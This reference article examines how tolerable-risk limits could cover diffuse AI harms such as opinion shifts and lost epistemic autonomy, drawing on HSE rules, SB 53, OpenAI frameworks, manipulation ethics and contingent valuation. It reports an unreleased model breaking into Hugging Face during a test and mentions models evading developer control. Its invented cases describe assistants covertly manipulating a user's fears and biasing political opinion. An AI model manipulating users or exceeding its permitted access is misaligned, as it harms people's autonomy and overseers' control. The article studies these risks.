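# Setting tolerable risk levels for harms that are not counted in casualties or dollars

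## What a tolerable risk level is and which harms it usually leaves out

A tolerable risk level is the most risk that a decision-maker will accept for the sake of some benefit, provided that someone keeps the risk under control. Regulators set such levels for nuclear power stations, chemical plants and other things that can kill people, usually as a chance of death. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to write similar limits in deaths, injuries or dollars. Some of the harms that people fear from AI fit none of those units. A chatbot that millions of people consult every day could tilt public opinion, or leave its users worse at forming their own judgements, without injuring anyone or costing anyone money. These are examples of diffuse harm, which here means harm spread thinly over many people or institutions, with no single event behind it and often no identifiable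 victim.

Much of the vocabulary of tolerable risk comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety. Its report *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) treats risk as the chance of something bad combined with its consequences, so an estimate needs an event, its probability and a measure of severity. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), a later and more general HSE document, defines a hazard as a thing's potential to cause harm, and a risk as the chance that "someone or something that is valued" will suffer from the hazard in some specified way. A tank of chlorine is a hazard wherever it stands, but how much risk it poses depends on who lives nearby and how good the valves are. The 2001 definition of risk covers harm to anything people value, which surely includes fair elections and a person's habit of thinking for herself.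 The range of harms narrows later, when risks are quantified.

HSE also distinguished "tolerable" from "acceptable", which people often use as synonyms. In its 1992 document, accepting a risk means being prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". Tolerating a risk means living with it because of the benefits, keeping it under review, and reducing it further where possible. Society as a whole can tolerate a risk that some of its members would never have agreed to.

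### Limits stated in deaths

HSE classifies risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. Unacceptable risks are ruled out whatever their benefits, except for exceptional reasons. Broadly acceptable risks are comparable to those that people treat as trivial in daily life. The upper boundary of the tolerable region is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who bear the risk in the wider interest of society. The lower boundary is 1 in a million per year for everyone. HSE estimated in 1992 that five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend carries a risk of death of about 1 in 100 per year, while the risk from lightning is about 1 in 10 million.

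Even when a risk is below the upper limit, British safety law requires operators to reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth. A plant that exposes its neighbours to a 1 in 20,000 chance of death is inside the limit but may still be breaking the law if a cheap valve would halve the risk. This duty matters more in practice than the upper limits, which HSE admits "rarely bite". For example, in 1999/2000 the death rate was 1 in 21,438 in British construction and 1 in 388,565 in the service sector.

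These figures limit the risk to any one person. For accidents that could kill many people at once, HSE uses an FN-curve, which shows, for each number N, how often accidents that kill N or more people are expected to happen. Imagine a site with three possible accidents: one that kills 10 people once in 1,000 years, one that kills 50 once in 10,000 years, and one that kills 200 once in 100,000 years. The frequency of accidents with 50 or more deaths is the sum of the last two, 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00011 a year, or about once in 9,000 years. HSE regards an accident with 50 or more deaths at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds once in 5,000 years, so the imaginary site is within the limit. HSE took this limit from the risk that ministers had judged just tolerable at Canvey Island on the Thames.

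The two kinds of limit can give different results for the same deaths. Suppose a site has 10,000 neighbours, and its only serious accident would kill 50 of them at random once in 5,000 years. Each neighbour's yearly risk is 1/5,000 × 50/10,000, or exactly 1 in a million, the level below which HSE calls a risk broadly acceptable. Yet the site as a whole is at the threshold of intolerable risk, because all 50 people would die in one accident. If the same expected number of deaths came from small separate accidents, the limit on large accidents would not apply.

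HSE proposed its numbers only for a narrow class of risks, mainly those that involve deaths, and called them guidelines to interpret with common sense. Industry still uses the 2001 document widely. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, a paper by the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticizes this practice. An average can also hide how deaths happen and who is harmed. In the late 1990s, gas in the home killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain a year, comfortably in the broadly acceptable region. HSE stepped up enforcement anyway, since some of the deaths happened because landlords had skipped cheap safety checks, and the victims were often young tenants.

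### The same form in AI rules

Nobody has agreed on figures like these for AI, as Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complain in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They distinguish a risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will withstand, from a risk threshold, the level above which someone has to act. They object that AI companies now set both without the public deliberation behind the limits for nuclear power. Legislators have since written some limits for AI that look much like HSE's.

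California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of the largest AI models. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and only three kinds of incident count:

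- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The British and Californian lines both use the number 50, but in different ways. HSE sets a frequency for 50 deaths and treats anything more frequent as intolerable. SB 53 gives no frequency, only the words "foreseeable and material", and does not forbid a model that poses such a risk. The developer must define its own thresholds, describe its precautions and publish the result. The 50 people and the $1 billion therefore determine which risks a company must consider, while the company decides how much of them to tolerate.

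Legislators choose the casualty threshold, and both California and New York changed theirs. An earlier draft of California's SB 53, which State Assembly staff analysed for a committee, set it at more than 100 people. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally defined "critical harm" as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. An amendment replaced this with California's definition, which uses a threshold of 50 people in a single incident, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

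OpenAI sets a much higher bar in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI closely tracks an AI capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe by that definition, new compared with what existing tools allow, and "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel the harm at once or cannot feasibly undo it. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

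OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks, explaining that persuasion risks do not fit its criteria and that many of them need solutions at the level of society. It pointed mainly to its definition of severe harm, which counts casualties and dollars, so a harm measured in neither could hardly qualify. Persuasion also fits awkwardly with the last criterion, which concerns whether a harm is immediate or irreversible, because a slow drift in opinion is not felt at once, though it might well be hard to reverse. Measurability looks like a weaker reason, since researchers had already found chatbots to be highly persuasive, as Fortune (2025) noted at the time. OpenAI can also write thresholds that don't count deaths or dollars. A model meets its "High" threshold for AI research if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This is a capability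 threshold, which limits what a model can do as a proxy for the harm it might cause.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The threshold is again 50 deaths or $1 billion from a single incident. Harmful manipulation is on the list of risks, as it is in the EU's own code of practice. But cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control each have three tiers of rising capability, while the entry for manipulation has none and describes the company's approach as "exploratory". The document also uses "acceptable levels" to mean any residual risk under which OpenAI will release a model, much of which HSE would call tolerable rather than acceptable.

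These texts may soon change. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Cybersecurity concerns prompted the rewrite. A coming model, Astra, seemed close to the critical threshold, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still classifying Astra under the existing framework.

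### Why diffuse harms slip through

If a tank at a chemical plant ruptures and kills people, we can tell when it happened and who died, and nobody will argue that the deaths might have been a good thing. Engineers can estimate how often such tanks fail, and a regulator can compare that estimate with a limit of once in 5,000 years.

Suppose an AI assistant with 10 million users has a slight bias towards a pension reform because of some quirk of its training. After a year, 51% of those users favour the reform, when 50% would have done so without the bias. The 100,000 extra supporters could be enough to decide a close vote.

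The change in opinion came about over many unremarkable conversations, so a rule about single incidents does not cover it. The same problem arises with deaths. If an assistant gave bad medical advice in 60 unconnected conversations and 60 people died, the total would exceed California's threshold of 50, but the harm would presumably still fall outside the definition because no single incident killed more than one person.

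There is no identifiable victim either. Nobody could pick out the 100,000 from the other users who favour the reform, and they would probably say that they had made up their own minds. This need not prevent regulators from setting a limit. Radiation mostly shortens lives through cancers that also have other causes, so nuclear regulators face a similar problem, but HSE still included those deaths in its limits. It could because scientists can estimate how many extra deaths a given dose will cause, and because everyone agrees that a death counts as a loss.

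The pension case lacks this agreement. Teachers and newspapers also change people's minds. Fortune reported that researchers at Cornell University and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories, and a limit on changed opinions would count this as damage. A 1 in 100 chance of dying in a year would horrify most people, but the same chance of changing one's mind about pensions is ordinary, and whether the change is a harm depends on how it came about. Even deaths are hard to compare. HSE noted that there are no generally agreed weights for the death of a child against that of an elderly person, or for death from a dreaded cause such as cancer.

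Older thinking about risk also tends to discount harms that are small for each person but affect many people. Khlaaf and Myers West recall an example from Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. On a scale of values centred on the individual, one person disabled for a year is a greater harm to society than 365 people each disabled for a day. Most people would probably agree. But on the same scale, the total harm from an AI assistant that slightly nudges each of 10 million people would be close to zero, even if the nudges matter a lot when they all point the same way.

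Some researchers want risk limits to cover more kinds of harm. The first version of *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, covered only malicious uses of advanced capabilities. After workshops with outside experts they extended it, arguing that a focus on capabilities leaves out long-term effects such as the decay of democratic norms. Their definition of intolerable risk now includes "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". This covers diffuse harm, but it depends on the word "unwelcome", and they do not settle who has to find the change unwelcome or how much change is too much. They deliberately do not draw red lines.

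Diffuse harms may not need a numerical limit. OpenAI says it sets its bar high so that the worst risks get the attention they deserve, and it handles political manipulation through usage rules and monitoring. HSE often sees no need for explicit boundaries because laws and established good practice already settle what is tolerable. For hazardous substances, it limits the concentration in the air that workers breathe without stating a probability of harm. A rule can therefore work without specifying a number of deaths. But good practice in a factory rests on long experience of what goes wrong there, and developers have no comparable experience of an assistant's influence on opinion from which to judge when to stop.

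### What a complete limit has to state

Any limit on risk has gaps unless it covers the eight questions below. The list is original to this reference, and later sections use it to examine existing limits and proposals. The last two columns apply it to HSE's line for major accidents and to California's definition.

| Part | What it settles | Major accidents (HSE) | Catastrophic risk (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
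| Endpoint | Which specific change counts | Deaths in one accident | Deaths, serious injuries or property damage in one incident of three listed kinds |
| Unit | How to count it | People killed | People; dollars |
| Baseline | What to compare it with | No accident | Partly stated: leaves out information that is already public |
| Population | Whose harm counts | People whom one major site could kill | Anyone |
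| Period | Over what time | One year | None |
| Maximum | How much is too much | 50 or more deaths, once in 5,000 years | More than 50 people or $1 billion, with no frequency |
| Required certainty | How sure one must be | An estimate is enough | "Foreseeable and material" |
| Response to a breach | What happens next | The operator reduces the risk or stops, barring exceptional reasons | The developer reports actual harm within 15 days |

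The baseline hardly matters for a chemical plant, because everyone knows what the neighbourhood is like without an explosion, but it matters a great deal in the pension case, because opinions change all the time for other reasons.

The following limit for the assistant answers all eight questions. On any national policy question, the share of adult users in one country who favour a given side may move by no more than 1 percentage point in a year, compared with similar people who did not use the assistant. The developer must show this with 95% confidence or withdraw the model until it has corrected the lean. The figures are invented, and the 1-point limit is the hardest to defend. HSE's numbers can't be used to justify it, because a one-in-a-million chance of death can't be converted into a point of public opinion.

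## Defining the harm and the baseline it is measured from

To defend a figure such as 1 percentage point, people have to say why the shift is a harm and what baseline they are measuring it from. Both are difficult, because calling public opinion distorted requires some undistorted opinion to compare it with, and philosophers disagree about what it takes to lose epistemic autonomy, meaning a person's ability to form beliefs through her own reasoning and choice of sources, without hidden or manipulative steering.

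An invented case illustrates most of the disagreement. Ruth, who is 58, wrongly believes that her country's pension fund is sound. The fund will run out of money in about twelve years. When she asks an AI assistant about it, the assistant could show her the official projections. Instead, it uses what she said in earlier conversations about her mother's poverty in old age, and keeps returning to that fear, warmly and without explaining why. Ruth comes to believe, correctly, that the fund will run out, but a hidden emotional appeal produced that belief. She would probably tell a friend that she had thought it through.

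### Does Ruth still think for herself?

The simplest account equates autonomy with self-reliance. In their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on epistemic autonomy, Matheson and Lougheed cite Elizabeth Fricker's description of a thinker who accepts "only what she has found out for herself". By that standard Ruth lost some autonomy, but she would have lost just as much by reading the official projections, which other people compiled. Fricker thought anyone who tried to live this way would be paranoid or irrational.

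Other philosophers ask whether a person relies on others in the right way. For Thomas Scanlon, an autonomous person may trust someone else's judgement if she can give her own reasons for thinking it likely to be correct. Ruth may well meet this condition if the assistant has answered her questions accurately for two years. Suppose it has, and that it is right about the pension fund too.

Ruth more clearly counts as autonomous on the account Tanesini defends in *Intellectual Autonomy and Its Vices*. A person holds a belief autonomously if she is answerable for it, meaning that she can weigh the reasons for and against it. Someone who goes sailing without checking the forecast has judged badly, but the judgement is still hers, because she could have considered staying ashore. A guru's indoctrinated follower can recite reasons for the guru's teaching but can no longer entertain the idea that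 the guru is wrong. Ruth is more like the sailor. Much hidden influence leaves autonomy intact on this account, so a developer who adopted it would look for harm only where users had lost the ability to consider the other side.

Carter (2020), in *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism*, argues that the history of a belief matters as well. He starts from Keith Lehrer's story of Mr Truetemp, who has a device in his head that, without his knowledge, gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. Most philosophers deny that Truetemp knows the temperature. Carter then upgrades the device so that it also installs supporting reasons. Truetemp still doesn't seem to know, and Carter's explanation is that the belief bypassed his own faculties. Ruth's case is milder because she did some thinking of her own, but her belief came largely from fear when it should have come from the projections. According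 to *Autonomous knowledge*, a review of Carter's book on the subject in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he makes an exception for beliefs the person could easily shed, which can still be autonomous.

If Carter is right, two people with the same beliefs and reasons today can differ in autonomy because of how they came to hold them. A survey of their present opinions would not reveal the difference. A researcher would need transcripts, or an experiment that tests whether Ruth's view shifts when she sees contrary evidence.

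*Epistemic Autonomy and the Shaping of Our Epistemic Lives* (Kawall 2024) gives the widest account of epistemic autonomy, which includes choosing one's own questions, sources and methods. Ruth asked about a fund's finances and got a conversation about her mother. On this account, she would have lost some control over her inquiry even if she could defend every belief she came away with.

### Did the assistant manipulate her?

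This depends just as much on the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in 2026, describes the main ones. An influential theory defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and could not easily notice. What Ruth's assistant did fits this definition. But nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss, and most people would still call them manipulative. Some philosophers therefore also count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation, which would include nagging but probably not what happened to Ruth.

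Theories of manipulation as trickery are based on a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Ruth is a hard case for them because she is 58 and the fund is failing, so some fear is appropriate. By their account, the assistant manipulated her if it left her in a panic, but not if it induced only that much fear.

Other theories tie manipulation to reasoning. On the broadest version, every non-rational influence is wrong, including graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, which few people object to. On Massimo Renzo's narrower version, manipulators interfere with a person's efforts to respond to the reasons she has, and they can do so even when she ends up doing the right thing for the wrong reason. If the same is true of beliefs, the truth of Ruth's belief doesn't show that she wasn't manipulated.

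Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition of manipulation will work. He treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as secrecy and the exploitation of a psychological weakness, so cases shade gradually into ordinary influence. This makes them hard for a regulator to count. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks law can manage with an approximate definition, provided it picks out the forms that government ought to regulate. That seems enough for setting a limit on risk.

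Few if any philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man manipulates a woman into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. He may have been right to do it, but it would have been better to find another way. Sarah Buss is less worried, arguing that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices and is often benign, as in courtship.

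### Process harm and outcome harm

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm comes from how someone influences a person, when the influence exploits the person's biases or bypasses their reasoning. Outcome harm comes from what follows. Ruth suffered process harm on most of the theories above, but no obvious outcome harm. Honest argument can cause outcome harm without process harm, as when a friend gives a parent sound reasons to cook a nutritious meal and neither of them knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

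El-Sayed and colleagues recommend giving process more attention, partly because companies had concentrated on outcomes and partly because outcomes are hard to classify. For example, advice to count calories helps one user and endangers another who is already underweight, whereas almost everyone objects to manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues also expect manipulation to cause bad outcomes later, because people make worse choices when someone has exploited their biases.

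The two kinds of harm need different endpoints. A process endpoint might be the share of conversations in which the model uses a manipulative technique, which a developer can measure from transcripts. An outcome endpoint might be the share of users whose opinion moved. Ruth's conversation counts against a process limit. It counts against an outcome limit only if every change of mind is treated as a harm, including that of a user who changed her mind after reading the official projections. If the endpoint were the number of false beliefs, Ruth's conversation would count as an improvement.

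The assistant that leans towards pension reform is the opposite case. Each of its answers could be accurate and polite but give slightly more space to the reform's advantages than to its costs. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the features that contribute to harmful persuasion, but in a single conversation it would look like ordinary brevity. The assistant would probably pass a process test, and the only evidence of its influence would be the 100,000 extra supporters. A limit that used only one kind of endpoint would miss one of these two cases.

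A process endpoint also has to cover manipulation that nobody intended. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective. That definition fits the pension assistant poorly, because its lean came from a quirk of training and nobody gave it an objective. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining manipulative output as output that exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making, whether or not anyone intended it. They admit that manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate persuasion in practice. A fitness coach can cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client about his body in the same session.

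*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* also uses belief shift as a measurable effect of manipulation. This works in an experiment, where the researchers planted the hidden objective themselves. Elsewhere, it is impossible to tell from a shift alone whether manipulation or a good argument caused it.

Lost autonomy needs a further endpoint, because people can lose it without any manipulation. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes two routes: stealth influence, as with Ruth, and substitution, in which a long-term user gradually stops forming her own reasons and consulting people who might disagree with her. Substitution can happen even if every answer she gets is honest. The harm, if it is one, is what she can no longer do without the assistant, so a researcher would have to test her reasoning with the assistant switched off. Some of this loss hardly matters. Matheson and Lougheed point out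 that nobody minds deferring to an archaeologist about the age of an artefact, while many philosophers see something wrong with adopting moral views on someone else's say-so. A limit on substitution might therefore cover moral and political judgement but not, say, mental arithmetic.

### Four baselines

Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* that any claim that AI affects democracy needs a stated intervention, a stated outcome and a comparison. The obvious reference point for a process endpoint, such as manipulation, is no manipulation at all, but an outcome endpoint, such as a change in opinion, has no obvious reference point because there is no correct state of opinion to compare against.

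The choice of baseline can change the result completely. Suppose that 46% of the pension assistant's users favoured the reform on the day the assistant was released, a year ago. Now 51% of them do, as do 50% of similar people who never used it. A typical newspaper campaign moves its readers by 2 points. When a random sample of citizens spends a weekend hearing experts on both sides, 60% end up in favour. All these figures are invented.

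| Baseline | What the 51% is compared with | What counts as harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Similar people without the assistant (50%) | Any shift that the assistant causes | 1 point |
| The present | Opinion on the day of release (46%) | Any change from today | 5 points |
| Ordinary influences | The effect of a newspaper campaign (2 points) | A shift larger than usual | None |
| Undistorted debate | Opinion after a fair hearing (60%) | Distance from that opinion | 9 points, though the assistant reduced it |

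The first baseline, no AI, isolates what the assistant did, so it is the natural choice for an experiment. As AI spreads, though, the comparison understates the effect, because people who avoid chatbots still read articles that chatbots helped to write and talk to friends who use them. This baseline also treats every effect as suspect, including beneficial ones. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) raises the possibility that AI agents will protect people against manipulation by others, but an assistant that talked its users out of a false rumour would score badly against this baseline.

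Taking the present as the baseline is simple, but nobody thinks that opinion on release day was correct, and 4 of the 5 points in the table would have come about anyway. A more sensible version compares each new model with the models already in use, but then the baseline moves. Five successive models could each shift opinion by 1 point without breaching a 1-point limit, although together they would shift it by 5. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, also note that channels of public participation have long favoured organised and wealthy groups, and a present-day baseline counts that bias as zero harm.

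Nobody has settled how harmless advertising, campaigning and partisan news are, so the fact that people put up with them doesn't settle whether it is unfair to hold an assistant to a stricter standard. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the target of advertising to a man beset by demons that fill him with a passion for silk shirts and chamber pots. Michael Phillips's 1997 review of the empirical evidence concluded that some advertising is manipulative but that critics vastly overestimate its power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also has a good reply to the argument that some influence is inevitable. Passengers on a crowded underground train are bound to bump into each other, but that doesn't entitle anyone to shove a rival for a job out of the door. The table also compares only the size of each influence. Ruth's assistant might move opinion less than a newspaper does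 and still do it in a way that people would reject. Whether existing influence can fix the size of a limit is a separate question.

Only the fourth baseline gives the word "distorted" its full meaning. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas described an ideal debate in which "no force except that of the better argument" counts. Keith Dowding's conditions for persuasion in a democracy are more specific, and rule out appeals to reasons that the persuader doesn't accept or emotions that the persuader doesn't share. An AI system could hardly meet the condition on emotions if, as El-Sayed and colleagues believe, it has none. No human debate has met Habermas's ideal either. Tanesini argues that autonomy can't consist in the absence of outside influence and emotion, because nearly all human thinking involves both. The way information is presented is never neutral either. A surgeon has to give a patient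 either the survival rate or the death rate first, and some evidence suggests that a 90% survival rate persuades more patients than a 10% death rate. Similarly, the weekend debate in the table would depend on who picked the experts.

For an outcome endpoint, the best baseline is probably a group of similar people who don't use the assistant, for as long as researchers can find them. This comparison measures the size of the shift, but deciding whether the shift was for the worse takes a judgement about process or about what a fair debate would look like. Mentxaka and colleagues argue more generally that causal evidence can inform a democratic judgement but can't determine which trade-offs are legitimate.

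### Harm to individuals and harm to a society

The harms discussed so far fall on individual users such as Ruth. Smuha (2021) argues in *Beyond the individual*, a paper on EU law, that this leaves out societal harm. If a biased facial recognition system discriminates against a black man, he suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of the individual harms to everyone the system mistreats in this way. But everyone in the country, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and damage to that interest is societal harm. Voter manipulation also causes societal harm, because someone who has never used a chatbot still has to live under the government that manipulated voters elect.

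Smuha gives several reasons why the law tends to miss societal harm. Individuals often don't know that anything has happened to them, or the harm to each is too small to be worth a lawsuit, or they agreed to the practice in return for some personal gain. The societal harm also tends to appear late, and only after the practice has been repeated many times. In *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis for Sweden's trade agency, Lund finds the same gap in current EU rules, which largely leave out the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

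Uniformity of opinion can harm a society even when each of its members judges more accurately. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues list it among seven ways in which AI could weaken a society's ability to form shared judgements and act on them. They worry that people who rely on similarly trained models will express a narrower range of ideas. If 101 citizens vote on a question that has a right answer, and each judges correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 98% of the time because individual errors tend to cancel out. This is the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If all 101 instead follow the advice of the same assistant, which is right 70% of the time, each citizen is more likely to be right than before, but the majority is right only 70% of the time.

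No individual's beliefs have become less reliable, and any endpoint averaged over individuals would show a gain. They are worse off only as citizens, because they have to live with worse collective decisions. The example exaggerates, since real voters read the same newspapers and were never independent.

Agreement is dangerous only when everyone's errors have the same source. Nearly everyone accepts that smoking causes cancer, and this is fine because many separate lines of research led to that conclusion. An endpoint for uniformity would have to measure the spread of opinions as well as the average. If equal numbers of users rated a pension reform 2 and 8 out of 10, and all of them drifted to 5, the average would not change, and a limit on average opinion would not detect the shift.

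Smuha points out that even an abstract interest can be measured by breaking it into parts. The World Justice Project, for example, publishes an index of the rule of law in different countries.

### Can harms that nobody notices add up?

A sceptic might still ask how a serious harm can consist of nudges that are each too small to notice. The philosopher Derek Parfit posed this puzzle in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and David Edmonds has retold it in the *New Statesman*. In one case, a torturer turns a victim's dial from 1 to 1,000, leaving the victim in agony. In another, a thousand torturers each turn the dials of a thousand victims by one notch. No victim can feel the difference that any one torturer makes, yet all of them end up in the same agony.

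Everyone in this debate accepts that the agony is real and serious, but they disagree about what each torturer did wrong. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if its own effect is imperceptible. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to explain the wrong without appealing to sets. He argues that if many small contributions produce a harm, at least one of them must make a difference, and each contributor runs a small risk that it will be his.

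Kagan's reasoning suits elections. Suppose the pension reform goes to a referendum in which all the users vote, and that without the assistant, any result between a defeat by 2 million votes and a victory by 2 million would be equally likely. One person who switches sides changes the margin by 2 votes, so her chance of deciding the result is 2 in 4 million, or 1 in 2 million. If this were a yearly risk of death, HSE would call it broadly acceptable. But the assistant changed 100,000 votes, and together they have a 5% chance of deciding the result.

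Nefsky replied to Kagan that some collective harms may have no tipping point. Pain might grow from mild to severe without any single increase that makes it severe, just as no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. This objection seems right about slower harms, since a country's public debate could decline over twenty years without any one conversation making the difference. Shrader-Frechette (1987) had already criticized Parfit for using unrealistic examples and assuming that cause and effect are easy to trace. She argued that probabilistic risk assessment, the kind of method that nuclear regulators use, handles imperceptible harms better. It assigns a probability to the total harm and doesn't need to identify the contribution that tipped it.

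A regulator can leave much of this dispute unsettled, because the thousand torturers are separate people, while an AI assistant usually has one developer. The company that releases the pension assistant is responsible for all 10 million nudges. Its decision to release the assistant moves opinion by a full point, which a large enough survey could detect even if no user noticed.

When several companies are involved, a limit on each product doesn't cap their combined effect. If five assistants each moved national opinion by 0.2 points in the same direction, each would be well within a 1-point limit, but together they would reach it. More companies could then enter the market and move opinion further without any of them breaching the limit. To cap the total, the regulator would have to set a maximum for all the assistants together and divide it among their developers.

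## Putting a price on the harm, and where that fails

One way to weigh a shift in public opinion against other harms is monetization, which expresses each harm as a sum of money so that it can be added to other costs and benefits. If each point of distorted opinion had a price, a regulator could tighten the limit on the pension assistant until the next step would cost more than the price of the distortion it would prevent.

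Regulators already put a price on preventing deaths, although they price small reductions in risk rather than lives. Sunstein (2014) explains the method in *The Limits of Quantification*, drawing on three years as head of the White House office that reviews regulations. If people will pay at most $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, then 100,000 people would together pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies were using about that figure when he wrote.

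A harm can be priced by willingness to pay, the most someone would give up to avoid it, or by willingness to accept, the least they would take to put up with it. Ruth's assistant steered her with hidden appeals to her fear of poverty. She might pay $20 a year for an assistant that never did this, yet demand $2,000 a year to let it continue, or refuse at any price. Her income limits how much she can pay but not how much she can demand.

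Choosing between the two questions partly means deciding who holds the right. If Ruth has to pay to avoid manipulation, the developer is in effect entitled to manipulate her. In a similar example from Sunstein, people in wheelchairs would each pay $200 a year to use public toilets without help. The law gave them that access as a right, so nobody thinks the government should charge them $200 for it.

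For many goods, economists can infer prices from behaviour, such as the extra that people pay for a house near a park. People also pay for newspapers they trust, but they cannot buy an undistorted national debate, so the remaining option is to ask them what they would pay for one.

### The Exxon Valdez survey

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Hausman, Leonard and McFadden later valued the lost recreation at about $4 million. But many Americans who would never visit that coast still minded the damage, and economists call what they lost "passive-use value".

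After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the state of Alaska paid for a survey to estimate the harm to people who did not use the affected area. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes the survey. Contingent valuation means asking people what they would pay for something if there were a market for it. Interviewers visited a national sample of households, described the damage, and proposed a system of escort ships that would prevent another such spill for ten years. Each household then said whether it would vote for the scheme if it cost them a one-off tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120, chosen at random. About two thirds said yes at $10 and about one third at $120. From these answers, the researchers estimated that the median household would pay about $31, or $2.8 billion across some 91 million households.

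This is the closest precedent for pricing a diffuse harm. Each household's loss was small, and hardly any could have shown a court a bill.

Exxon settled with the governments in 1991 for about $1 billion, on top of its clean-up costs. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules on damages for future spills, asked a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether such surveys could be trusted. The *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (1993) concluded that a well-run survey is reliable enough to be the starting point for a court's assessment. Its conditions were demanding: interviews should preferably be face to face, the question should be a yes-or-no vote on a stated cost, and interviewers should remind people what else they could do with the money. When in doubt about the design, researchers should choose the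 option that gives the lower figure. The panel therefore preferred willingness to pay, although it regarded willingness to accept as the correct measure of damage already done.

The panel was cautious because people tend to offer more when they don't actually have to pay. In a Norwegian study, people said they would pay significantly more to join an environmental organisation than they paid when given the chance. A household that offers $50 to prevent one spill might also offer the same for each of a hundred other causes, and soon exceed its income.

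A survey about opinion would face a further problem, because people disagree about whether a given shift in opinion is a harm. Carson and colleagues did not have this problem, since hardly anyone welcomes oil on a beach. If interviewers asked what households would pay to prevent the 100,000 extra supporters of the pension reform, people who favour the reform might want to pay for more supporters instead, so the answers would largely measure how people feel about pensions.

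### The same price for 2,000 birds or 200,000

Exxon paid for its own research into survey prices. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports the best-known experiment. Shoppers at two malls filled in a questionnaire on the most they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which waterfowl die. Each shopper read only one figure for the number of birds the covers would save, either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000.

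| Birds saved | Mean offer | Median offer | Mean offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

Raising the number of birds saved from 2,000 to 200,000 increased the mean offer by 10%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Offers may reasonably rise more slowly as the number grows, since the first birds saved may matter most. But Arrow and colleagues remarked that it is hard to see consistent choices in paying $80 for the first 2,000 birds and almost nothing for the next 198,000. Critics of the method suspect that respondents are paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, which does not depend on the size of the cause.

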